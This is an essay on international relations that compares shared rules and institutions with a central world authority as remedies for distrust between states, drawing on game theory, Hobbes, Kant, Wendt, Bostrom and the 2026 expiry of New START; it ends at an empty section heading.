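# Shared Rules or a Central Authority: Which Better Reduces Suspicion Among Rival States?

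## Suspicion among states and the two proposed remedies

No government stands above the world's states, so a state that signs a treaty cannot expect a court to enforce it the way a citizen who signs a contract can. Each state has to judge for itself how far to trust the others, and a bad judgement can lead to war or to an arms race that neither side wanted. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about the remedy. Some would give states a common authority with the power to compel them, while others think binding rules and lasting institutions can remove most of the suspicion without one. A third group expects fear to return whenever power shifts between states, whatever the rules. The debate developed around armies, fleets and nuclear weapons, and it now extends to competition between states to build advanced AI.

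The nuclear case has become more pressing. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in 2010, and it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Its expiry left the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Six months later, Moscow and Washington had no dialogue about a successor, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian daily Kommersant. Another treaty might make the two governments less afraid of each other, or that might require an authority above them both.

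### The terms of the argument

In this field, anarchy means the absence of a government above states, not disorder. The term is newer than textbooks imply. In *Farewell to Anarchy*, Korvela (2018) looked for the idea in Thucydides, Machiavelli and Hobbes, the supposed founders of the tradition, and did not find it. The phrase "international anarchy" appeared around 1916, and scholars built the discipline around it only in the 1980s. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues pointed out that even extreme cases of anarchy have rules, starting with those that define a sovereign state.

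Anarchy lacks a sovereign in the older sense of the word, a final authority that can settle disputes and compel obedience. Thomas Hobbes thought frightened individuals needed such an authority. A central authority is one body with the power to decide for its members and, in its strong form, to force them to comply. An inspectorate that may only look and report is a weaker central body. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, objected to equating centralisation with enforcement. The International Monetary Fund, for example, gathers and publishes its members' balance-of-payments figures, which is a central task but hardly a coercive one.

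A binding rule is an obligation that states have accepted as law, whether or not anyone can force them to keep it. An institution is a lasting set of rules and procedures that shapes what states do and expect of each other. It does not need a headquarters or staff. Diplomatic immunity, for example, has no bureaucracy or enforcement mechanism, yet international affairs would be hard to conduct without it.

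### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the central problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each worries that the others may attack or dominate it, so it gathers power to be safe. That power makes its neighbours less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the preparations continue even if no group is aggressive. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time and, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), saw no prospect that statesmen would overcome their mutual distrust.

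Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that much of what a state does to protect itself leaves other states less safe. In private life, people can usually protect themselves without endangering others, for example by putting bars on their windows.

Jervis illustrated the international case with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that the two fleets were not comparable. A superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought this argument was half right. Germany did build its navy for use against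 Britain, but the British often overlooked that Britain could seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade in any quarrel, as the Germans knew well.

Misreading makes suspicion worse. A government sure of its own peaceful aims may assume that its rivals are sure of them too, and so take their alarm as proof of guilt. Jervis quoted US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told senators in 1949 that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and trust a hostile rival. In the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about 1914, British leaders took Hitler for a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy. Because suspicion is sometimes correct, a remedy that only made states more trusting could be worse than no remedy.

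### Two games

Distrust covers two different problems, and two small models from game theory show the difference. In both models, two states have agreed to limit their arms. Each state chooses whether to keep the limit (cooperate) or break it (defect) without knowing the other's choice. Each pair of numbers gives the payoffs, or what the outcome is worth, to state A and then to state B.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after two suspects who each do better by informing on the other, though both would get lighter sentences if both kept quiet.

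| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state gets 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a cheat. The order of these values defines the game. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) notes a usual second condition, that steady cooperation should beat taking turns at cheating each other. These numbers meet it, since 3 is more than the average of 5 and 0. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. A can expect 3*p* on average from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, from defecting, so defecting is better whatever *p* is. Trust therefore does not help, because A would gain by breaking the limit even if it were certain that B would keep it.

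The Stag Hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is every hunter's favourite outcome. A hunter may still leave for fear that the others might misunderstand the situation, lack the self-control to let a rabbit pass, or doubt some member of the party. Jervis observed that voicing this fear makes it more likely to come true.

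If *p* is the probability that the other side will cooperate, cooperating now brings A an expected 4*p*, and defecting brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must be at least two thirds. If suspicion is the probability that the other side will break faith, a state with these payoffs has reason to cooperate only when its suspicion is at most one third.

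Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, generalized this result. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual peace is worth 1 and mutual conflict 0. A state receives *g* if it attacks a peaceful opponent and loses *l* if it stays peaceful while the opponent attacks. Some states are "bad" types that always attack, and peace is possible only if each side believes the chance of facing one is at most (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*). In the table above, *g* is one half and *l* is 1, so the threshold is again one third.

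They also show that passing the threshold makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because if each state expects the other to defect, it is still sensible to defect. Trust must also be mutual. If everyone knows that state A is peaceful, but A seriously doubts that state B is, A will arm. Even a peaceful B, knowing of A's doubts, will expect this and arm as well, even though it knows A is peaceful.

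The threshold also depends on the stakes. If keeping faith with a cheat were worth −4 instead of 0, because the victim would lose a war and not just a race, the required confidence would rise from two thirds to six sevenths. Jervis thought this cost was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. It was also part of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had a large enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Two officials could therefore agree about how likely the Soviet Union was to build the bomb and still disagree about whether to race.

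Observing the other side also helps. Suppose that A moves first and B responds to what it sees. If A defects, B will too, and A gets only 2. With the same payoffs, A can now risk cooperating at a suspicion of up to one half, provided that B never misreads the move. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula, if B mistakes one peaceful move in four for a hostile one, the tolerable level falls back to one third, the same as without observation.

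The Stag Hunt is an assurance problem: each side would keep the agreement if it were confident enough that the other would. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an enforcement problem, because each side gains by cheating even when the other complies. Inspection and reassurance can be enough to solve an assurance problem, because only the states' beliefs have to change. In an enforcement problem, the payoffs have to change. With the payoffs in the table above, a penalty of more than 2 for every act of cheating would make cooperating the better choice whatever the other side did. A reliable penalty would also help in the Stag Hunt, where a fine of 1 would cut the required confidence from two thirds to one third. This is the strongest abstract argument for an authority that can punish. However, states may not trust whoever levies the fine, and when rivals deal with each other repeatedly, the loss of future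 cooperation can sometimes serve as the penalty.

It is often unclear which game two real states are in. Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, warned against assuming that every conflict results from a missed common interest. Sometimes both governments prefer an arms race to arms control, which game theorists call Deadlock, and then better information will not help. Governments can also misdescribe their own position. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum that analyzed railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan almost exactly as a game theorist would. It covered Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, but left out the possibility that neither would build.

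### From informal norm to armed authority

"Rules or authority" names the two ends of a range. The remedies between them differ in how much power states hand over.

| Remedy | What each state gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal norm | Nothing it cannot take back at will | Russia's offer to observe New START's expired limits if the United States does |
| Treaty | The legal right to do what the treaty forbids | The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
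| Treaty with inspection | Some secrecy as well | New START as its negotiators designed it |
| Body that decides by vote | The right to refuse a decision it dislikes, unless it holds a veto | The United Nations Security Council |
| Authority with its own force | The practical means of refusing | None worldwide; a national government over its citizens |

The weakest measures in the range have little content, but they have some. In November 2026, Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Such a statement sets a shared expectation but contains no number that anyone could check.

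States are more willing to hand over power than the word "anarchy" suggests, and they do it in pieces. European governments accepted majority voting under the Single European Act and later gave up national control of their money. In the World Trade Organization, central panels judge disputes but leave the injured country to retaliate within set limits. The Charter of the United Nations allows the Security Council to take enforcement action, but the Council has no army and depends on troops that members choose to lend. A stronger rule also does not always mean a stronger authority. *The Concept of Legalization* treats precision and delegation, the grant of authority to a third party, as separate dimensions, and *The Concept of International Delegation* adds that a very precise rule may go with little delegation.

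Any rule above the level of an informal norm can be legally binding, whether or not it is enforced. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. For Abbott and colleagues, a state is legally bound when the rules, procedures and discourse of international law apply to its conduct. They deliberately left coercion by a sovereign out of the definition because almost no international institution would meet that requirement. The 1963 test ban is binding and precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal provisions for punishment, although its members face severe enforcement problems. Koremenos (2014)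 argued that states omit such provisions on purpose and that members understand punishment is possible without them. If so, it is too strong to call the treaty "unenforced".

New START took several of these forms in six years. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped the required data exchanges, though both sides said they still observed the limits. After the treaty lapsed, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026).

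According to *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report carried by the radio station WHEE, Washington accused Russia of violating the treaty over inspections but never of exceeding its limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told ABC that the legally binding limits had themselves restrained any Russian build-up. She has reason to think well of a treaty she negotiated, and she also said that American intelligence could tell without Russian help whether Moscow was keeping its promises. Russia may have stayed within the limits because they were law or because it expected the United States to notice a violation, and its compliance alone cannot show which.

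## The case for a common power over states

A penalty for cheating needs someone to impose it. The classic case for such an enforcer is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people without a government will fear and attack one another, even if most would rather live quietly, and that only a power strong enough to overawe them all can stop it. Advocates of a world authority apply the same reasoning to states.

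### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes began with the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger, so strength alone makes nobody safe. This equality also gives everyone similar hopes, and when two people want something that only one can have, they become enemies.

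Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (his word for mistrust) and glory. Competition leads people to attack for gain, mistrust for safety, and glory over trifles such as a smile or a differing opinion. Mistrust is the most troubling of the three because it can drive even people who want nothing from their neighbours to attack them. Anyone who plants and builds on good land can expect others to come in force and take the harvest, and perhaps the owner's life or liberty. The invader then faces the same danger from someone else. Hobbes thought the most reasonable protection was "anticipation", which means overpowering everyone you can until nobody left is strong enough to threaten you.

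A few aggressors are enough to set this off. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would be content within modest bounds, but they cannot survive for long by defence alone while the conquerors keep growing, so they have to expand too. This resembles the security dilemma but is bleaker. As Bull (1981) pointed out in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, people who warn about arms races today usually think the danger is avoidable or comes from misperception. On Hobbes's account the conflict is real, because two states that each seek safety through superior power cannot both be superior.

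Hobbes held that rivals are at war for as long as each knows the other is disposed to fight, even when they are not fighting. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. To readers who found this too dark, he replied that they lock their doors and chests even though laws and armed officers protect them.

People in this condition have reason to seek peace, and to give up their claim to everything if others will do the same. But one side has to go first, with no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes therefore wrote that an agreement resting on mutual trust is void "upon any reasonable suspicion".

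Hobbes concluded that "covenants, without the sword, are but words" because he found no adequate substitute for force. Pride in keeping one's word is too rare to rely on, and oaths work only as far as people fear God. A small alliance offers little security, because a few extra fighters on the other side can decide the battle. A large crowd is no better if its members follow their own separate judgements, and an alliance against a common enemy breaks up after the victory.

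The remedy is a common power that can compel everyone equally by threatening a punishment greater than the benefit of breaking an agreement. People create it when each agrees with every other to hand the right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, which can then use their combined strength. The fear of going first is then no longer reasonable, so whoever agreed to go first must do so.

### What a penalty changes

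Hobbes's requirement for the punishment is easy to state in numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that an authority catches a cheating state with probability *q* and fines it an amount *F*. The expected fine is *qF*, and state A's expected payoffs become:

| A's choice | If B cooperates | If B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| A defects | 5 − *qF* | 1 − *qF* |

The expected fine *qF* now has to reach 2, the same threshold as when the fine was certain. Complying is then A's best choice whatever B does (at exactly 2, A is indifferent if B complies), so A no longer needs to judge B's intentions. The great attraction of a common power is that it could work between states that go on thinking the worst of each other. If the threat succeeds, the authority also never has to fine a guilty state.

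The same penalty works in the Stag Hunt, where A gains 2 by defecting against a defector and loses 1 by defecting against a cooperator. An expected fine of 2 again makes cooperation safe. The two thresholds match only because of the numbers in the tables, but an expected fine larger than the biggest gain from cheating works in either game. The authority therefore doesn't need to know which game the states are playing.

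A common power that can punish also makes it less important to settle a dispute over what causes conflict in Hobbes's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, some scholars find a Prisoner's Dilemma there, while others blame short-sightedness or the passions of proud and envious people. Hobbes's worry about going first seems closer to an assurance problem. A large enough penalty would make cooperation the better choice in both games, though it is less certain to restrain people whose passions overrule their judgement.

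A penalty that is too small can make a state more tempted to cheat the more it trusts its rival. Let *p* again be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. A's expected gain from cheating is then *p* + 1 − *qF*. If the expected fine, *qF*, is 1.5, A expects to gain from cheating whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to cooperate. A half-strong authority therefore makes A's beliefs about B matter again.

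The fine needed to deter cheating also depends on how often the authority detects it. The fine has to be 4 if the authority catches half the cheats and 20 if it catches one in ten. If it catches none, no fine is large enough. Suppose the authority also fines an innocent state with probability *r*, so that the condition becomes (*q* − *r*)*F* ≥ 2. If it catches half the cheats but wrongly fines a quarter of the honest states, the fine has to be 8, and an honest state can expect to lose 2 to wrongful fines. Two honest states would then get 1 each, the same as they would get from mutual cheating with no authority.

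The fine is also limited to what the authority has the power to collect. To make a nuclear-armed state pay, the authority would need either forces that the state could not defy or the help of many other states.

### Why Hobbes stopped at the state

Hobbes knew that his description fitted rulers. He wrote that kings face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' lands. He never proposed a master over kings, although his argument seems to imply that they need one as much as their subjects do. The only universal kingdom he discussed was God's, and in Bull's view the idea of a covenant among sovereigns does not seem to have occurred to him.

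Bull doubted that this silence contradicted Hobbes's premises. People submit to a ruler partly to form a group large enough to resist outsiders, and humanity as a whole has no outsiders to resist. Hobbes also qualified the gladiator passage by saying that kings protect their subjects' industry by keeping up their guard, so the independence of states does not bring the misery that comes with the independence of individuals. Order inside the frontier brings anarchy outside it, and Bull suggested that Hobbes, who had lived through the English Civil War, may have thought the order worth the anarchy. Bull added that states are less equal than individuals and harder to destroy.

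Bull tested this trade-off by imagining that all states agreed to disarm completely. They would still want enough armed men to keep order at home, and those forces would matter in relations between states. The old danger would return in a smaller form, and few people would abolish the police to remove it.

Hobbes's rules of reason include keeping agreements, protecting envoys and submitting disputes to arbitration. States can follow these rules without a sovereign, but they have to do so only when it is safe, and among armed rivals it often is not.

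Hobbes held that a ruler can gain sovereign power by force as well as by agreement, so a world government could also arise by conquest. Bull imagined a new Alexander who was close to ruling the world when other governments could no longer protect their people. A follower of Hobbes would seem bound to submit. Hobbes's theory has no place for the usual grounds for resisting a conqueror, such as the balance of power or a nation's right to independence.

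### Kant between a republic and a league

Unlike Hobbes, later writers argued for a world authority. According to Bull, popular works such as G. Lowes Dickinson's *The International Anarchy* did so by describing relations between states in nearly Hobbesian terms. On this view, Hobbes was right about the problem but failed to propose the obvious solution.

Immanuel Kant made the case in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He accepted that states without a common power live in a condition of war. The jurists Hugo Grotius, Samuel Pufendorf and Emer de Vattel held that law could regulate war between independent states. Kant called them "miserable comforters" because no common power could enforce their codes against a government that wanted to fight.

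Kant was less consistent about what should replace them, and Wendt (2003) traces the change in *Why a World State is Inevitable*. In an earlier essay on universal history, Kant seemed to favour a federation with powers of enforcement. In *Perpetual Peace* he still wrote that reason requires states, like individuals before them, to give up their lawless freedom, accept binding public laws and form a state of peoples that would eventually include everyone. But states do not want this, so he settled for a "negative surrogate", a growing league to avert war, while warning that hostility might break out at any time. Kleingeld, in *Kant's theory of peace*, describes this as a voluntary league of states with "republican" governments.

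Wendt attributed Kant's retreat from a world republic to three doubts: nobody in the eighteenth century could have enforced laws across the whole planet, states would not surrender their sovereignty, and a world state might become despotic. Modern technology has removed only the first. Kant thought a world republic was right in principle but recommended a league without the power to enforce its rules, so neither side of the debate can fully claim his support. If such a league could keep the peace, Hobbes's dismissal of covenants that no power enforces would be too sweeping.

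### A world state and a singleton

By the early 2000s, the idea of world government was returning to mainstream scholarship, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. The political scientist Alexander Wendt offered the boldest version, arguing that a world state will come whether or not anyone sets out to build it. He guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date.

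Wendt defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. A world state would require countries to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept a common procedure for making binding decisions about force. It would not need a single army or a single leader. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) described a minimal version that left taxation, education and culture to existing countries. They could keep their own armed forces, so long as they gave up the private right to decide when to use them.

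Wendt's argument starts with weapons. Without a government above them, states have reason to seek better arms than their rivals, and the rivals copy whatever works. War becomes more destructive with each round. Nuclear missiles can cross any frontier and destroy a state in one blow, which makes states more like the vulnerable individuals Hobbes described. Bull had already noted that this danger had not pushed governments towards a world contract. Many people thought nuclear fear made anarchy more tolerable, because it deterred war. Wendt accepted a similar point from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, that a nuclear attacker cannot expect to survive, so states may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty.

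Wendt therefore added a second force, which he took from Hegel. People and groups want others to recognise them as having standing and rights, and they will fight until they get it. He described five stages:

1. States recognise no rights in one another, and any of them may conquer the rest.
2. They recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully.
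4. They defend one another against attack.
5. They hand the final right to use force to a common authority.

In Wendt's account, every stage before the last is unstable. Even at the fourth stage, a member can leave, rearm and decide that foreigners no longer matter. Great powers have the least reason to take the final step. Wendt expected them to take it eventually, because weaker states and groups would acquire weapons destructive enough to make refusing dangerous.

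In the 2015 talk, Wendt pointed to an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, against fewer than 200 states now. The fall is striking, but it could end in a few large blocs that deter one another rather than a world state. The number of states has also risen since the Second World War. Wendt counted this in his favour too, because former colonies were winning recognition, but a theory supported by both falling and rising numbers is hard to test. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected to the word "inevitable", arguing that very little besides death is beyond human choice.

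In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a broader concept, the "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. A moral code that everyone followed and enforced might also qualify, if it coordinated behaviour well enough. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, including arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and warned that if it turned out badly, so would a whole civilisation.

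Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave a more urgent reason for wanting such an ability. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, unless that civilisation has unusually strong policing or global governance. His "safe first strike" case imagines a slightly different nuclear history in which missile submarines are easy to track, one explosion can destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and launches are hard to detect. Whichever side strikes first destroys the other and survives almost unharmed. Fear alone could then start a war that neither government wanted, as Hobbes's account of anticipation would predict.

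Bostrom wrote that the solution becomes trivial with effective global governance. The authority would ban the weapons, have them dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary, and it might keep an arsenal of its own in case anyone rebuilt theirs. But this is close to true by definition, since he defined strong global governance as the capacity to secure cooperation even where states have strong incentives to defect. The penalty condition shows how hard that would be. If a surprise attack on a complying rival were worth 50 instead of 5, the expected fine would have to rise from 2 to 47. Even that fine would come too late for the victim, so the authority would have to prevent the attack, not just punish it.

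Bostrom left open whether the urn contains a black ball, and said that the case for global governance is only as strong as the probability that it does. He did not say whether the benefits of such governance outweigh its dangers.

### Who would make the founding contract?

Hobbes's argument seems to undermine itself. If an agreement is worthless without an enforcer, so is the agreement to create one. Bull called this a classic difficulty of the theory. Wendt, following Kavka, explained that Hobbes was giving people reasons to obey a government they already had. Creating the first government is much harder, because everyone may gain from a common power while each still fears being the one who submits to it.

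Conquest avoids the problem, since a conqueror does not need the conquered to trust one another. Bostrom thought a single agency might gain the necessary lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or in molecular nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He also warned that trying to create a single world authority by force could be damaging and dangerous while others still had significant power. Rivals who saw the attempt coming would have reason to strike early, so it could start the war that the authority was supposed to prevent.

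A better reply is that neither state has to go first. In Hobbes's covenant, each person gives up the right of self-government on condition that the others do the same. Suppose two rival states sign a treaty that creates an authority only once both have joined. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, each state gets 3 if both sign and 1 if either refuses, because the arms race then continues. A state that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses, so it can sign without trusting the rival. The choice to create the authority therefore need not be a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the arms race is one.

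This answers much of the objection, but it leaves two problems. First, the members have to arm the authority by handing over their own weapons, and a state that delivers on time may find that its rival has hidden some. Handing them over in small steps would limit what a cheat could gain at each stage, provided that somebody could detect the cheating. Second, a state that expects to win the arms race, and values winning at more than 3, has no reason to sign.

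Hobbes imagined a fool who says that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it benefits him. Hobbes answered that nobody survives a state of war without allies, and that allies will not knowingly keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. If he is right, groups could hold together and grow before any sovereign existed. But that would weaken his larger argument, because fear of exclusion would then be enough to make some covenants hold without a sovereign to enforce them.

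Kant and Wendt relied on a change in the states themselves. Bull read Kant as expecting the spread of republican government to make possible the cooperation that existing states could not manage. Wendt expected states to develop a common identity as they recognised one another. But in Wendt's sequence, peaceful settlement of disputes and mutual defence both come before the world state. By the time the world state forms, most of the suspicion has gone, and its task is to keep that suspicion from returning. This is a good reason to want a world state, but it offers little to rivals who distrust each other now.

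Wendt also took up another problem: the soldiers and police of a common power are armed and could threaten one another, with no higher power over them. Since governments do exist, something other than a further layer of force must hold them together. They hold together partly because each soldier expects the rest to obey and does not want to mutiny alone. Wendt stressed legitimacy, the belief that the authority has a right to command. A world authority would need its forces to hold that belief, even though they would come from countries that had recently been preparing to fight each other.

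## The case that weak rules and institutions cause the fear

If shared belief can hold an army together without a second army to watch it, shared rules might do something similar for states, as many scholars think. No state has a government above it, yet some states fear each other intensely and others hardly at all. The lack of a government above them cannot explain that difference, so these scholars look for the cause in what states have come to expect of one another.

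### One anarchy, many levels of fear

A condition that is the same in every case cannot by itself explain why the cases differ. Anarchy exists between the United States and Canada just as it does between the United States and North Korea. If Americans fear one and not the other, something besides anarchy must help explain the difference.

Wendt gave this argument its best-known form a decade before he predicted a world state. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, accepted that most states look after their own security and trust nobody else to do it, but he denied that anarchy forces them to. He pointed out that American military power means different things to Canada and Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours. Wendt (1995), in *Constructing International Politics*, added that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones. He also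 doubted that a balance of arms explains the peace between Norway and Sweden, or between Nigeria and Benin.

The nuclear comparison also counts against the idea that weapons alone cause fear, since Britain would then frighten Americans far more than North Korea does. But the comparison leaves many other explanations open, because Britain is an ally, a democracy and a major trading partner, and it draws its submarine missiles from a stock shared with the United States Navy. American protection may also keep the peace among American allies, in which case they live in a milder anarchy than states with no common protector.

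Changes in relations between the same two states are better evidence, because geography at least stays the same. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and now have an open border, though there was no world government in either period.

Anarchy may still be necessary for the fear, as oxygen is for a house fire, even if it does not explain why some rivals are more afraid than others. The theorist Kenneth Waltz called anarchy a "permissive" cause, meaning that wars happen because nothing prevents them. A world government might therefore end the fear. The comparisons refute only the stronger claim that states without a government above them must fear one another. If that claim is false, there may be a less drastic remedy than a world government.

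Some realists, the scholars who see world politics mainly as a struggle for power, reply that a state can never be certain of its neighbours and so has to assume the worst. Wendt answered that he could not be certain of walking safely to class either. People act on probabilities, and governments can too. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a state can cooperate as long as its suspicion is no higher than one third.

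### A society of states

Bull explained that, in Hobbes's theory, every state will sooner or later show that it is ready to fight every other. The theory rules out lasting "security communities", groups of states that have given up the disposition to fight one another. It also rules out real law between states, because Hobbes defined law as the command of a sovereign.

Hugo Grotius, one of the jurists whom Kant mocked as comforters, held that law binds rulers even when no judge stands above them. Bull developed this tradition and described an "anarchical society" whose members recognise some common interests, accept common rules and work through shared institutions such as diplomacy and international law. A government in such a society may obey a rule that hurts it today because it relies on the same rules to protect its own envoys, trade and territory.

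The most important of these rules is sovereignty, which Wendt described as an institution of mutual recognition. Each state accepts the others' exclusive authority within their borders if they accept its own. This is an assurance problem that does not demand much trust. Wendt asked what keeps the United States from conquering the Bahamas, Nigeria from seizing Togo, or Australia from occupying Vanuatu. The victims could not stop them, and he thought that even sanctions would probably do the conquerors very little harm.

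One reply is that these conquests would not be worth the trouble. Wendt thought that larger states lacked interest in them because they recognised the smaller state's rights, much as people do not calculate whether to exploit their friends. He cited research by David Strang, who found that weak states fared very differently depending on whether they belonged to the community of states that recognised one another. Western governments conquered and enslaved peoples they did not recognise. The research supports Wendt, though perhaps less strongly than he suggested, because governments may have withheld recognition from peoples they already meant to conquer.

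Recognition also fails at times. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite having recognised its borders. Wendt expected great powers to be the slowest to rely on recognition because they have the arms to protect themselves, yet great powers need this remedy most.

### When the future does the punishing

Even a government that does not feel part of any society may keep an agreement out of self-interest if it expects to deal with the same rival again. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) asked when self-interested players with no authority above them would cooperate. He modelled their dealings as a Prisoner's Dilemma played repeatedly by the same pairs.

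The condition is easy to derive. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one point received in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls if a government cares less about the future or thinks the relationship may soon end. Suppose that state B cooperates until A cheats, and then defects for good. With the earlier payoffs, A can expect:

- 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ) from keeping the agreement
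- 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from breaking it

Cheating gains A 2 points now and costs it 2 points in every later round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. In general, let *T* be the payoff for cheating a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection. The condition is then:

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

Permanent retaliation is dangerous in practice, because a single misunderstanding would end cooperation forever. Under a milder strategy, tit for tat, a state starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. This lets cooperation resume after a defection, but a rival can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 5, then 0, then 5 again. With these payoffs, that is unprofitable only if δ is at least two thirds, so tit for tat requires states to value the future more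 than permanent retaliation does.

These thresholds assume that B really will reciprocate. Suppose instead that B may be a state that always defects, and let A's suspicion be the probability that it is. A has to choose between defecting in every round and cooperating until B cheats. If B turns out to be a cheat, A loses 1 point by having cooperated in the first round. If B reciprocates, A gains 2δ/(1 − δ) − 2 compared with defecting from the start. Weighing the two gives the highest suspicion at which A can still afford to cooperate:

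| Discount factor | Highest suspicion at which A can cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 6/7 |

Trust made no difference in a single round, but with a discount factor of 0.8, A can cooperate even if it thinks B is probably a cheat. As Wendt noted, counting future payoffs turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game. The prospect of losing later cooperation deters cheating, as Hobbes's fine does, but nobody has to collect a penalty. Unlike a large enough fine, it deters A only if A thinks B is likely enough to reciprocate.

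In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) applied this reasoning to world politics. They traced cooperation and discord largely to three conditions: how far the players' interests overlap, how much the future matters to them (the "shadow of the future") and how many players there are. They added that whether reciprocity succeeds may depend on the institutions in which states negotiate and on how issues are linked. They also argued that perceptions are often decisive.

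The arithmetic shows why such conditions matter. When interests overlap more, a state gains less by cheating or loses more when cooperation ends. The threat of retaliation deters A only if B would learn that A had cheated, and slow detection lets A earn 5 points for more rounds. The number of members matters because a group that abandons an agreement to punish one member also hurts those who kept it, and each member would rather have someone else carry out a narrower punishment.

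Institutions can improve most of these conditions without any power to force states to comply. Regular meetings make another round more likely, and published figures make cheating easier to notice. The parties also do not have to like each other. In the First World War, small units in opposing trenches spared one another in defiance of their high commands.

Reciprocity is harder to sustain when the stakes are high. For the surprise attack worth 50 points in the earlier example, cooperation would require a discount factor of at least 47/49, or about 0.96, and a state that the attack destroyed could never retaliate. Reciprocity is therefore much better suited to maintaining gradual arms limits than to preventing the safe first strike Bostrom describes.

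### Enmity that states learn

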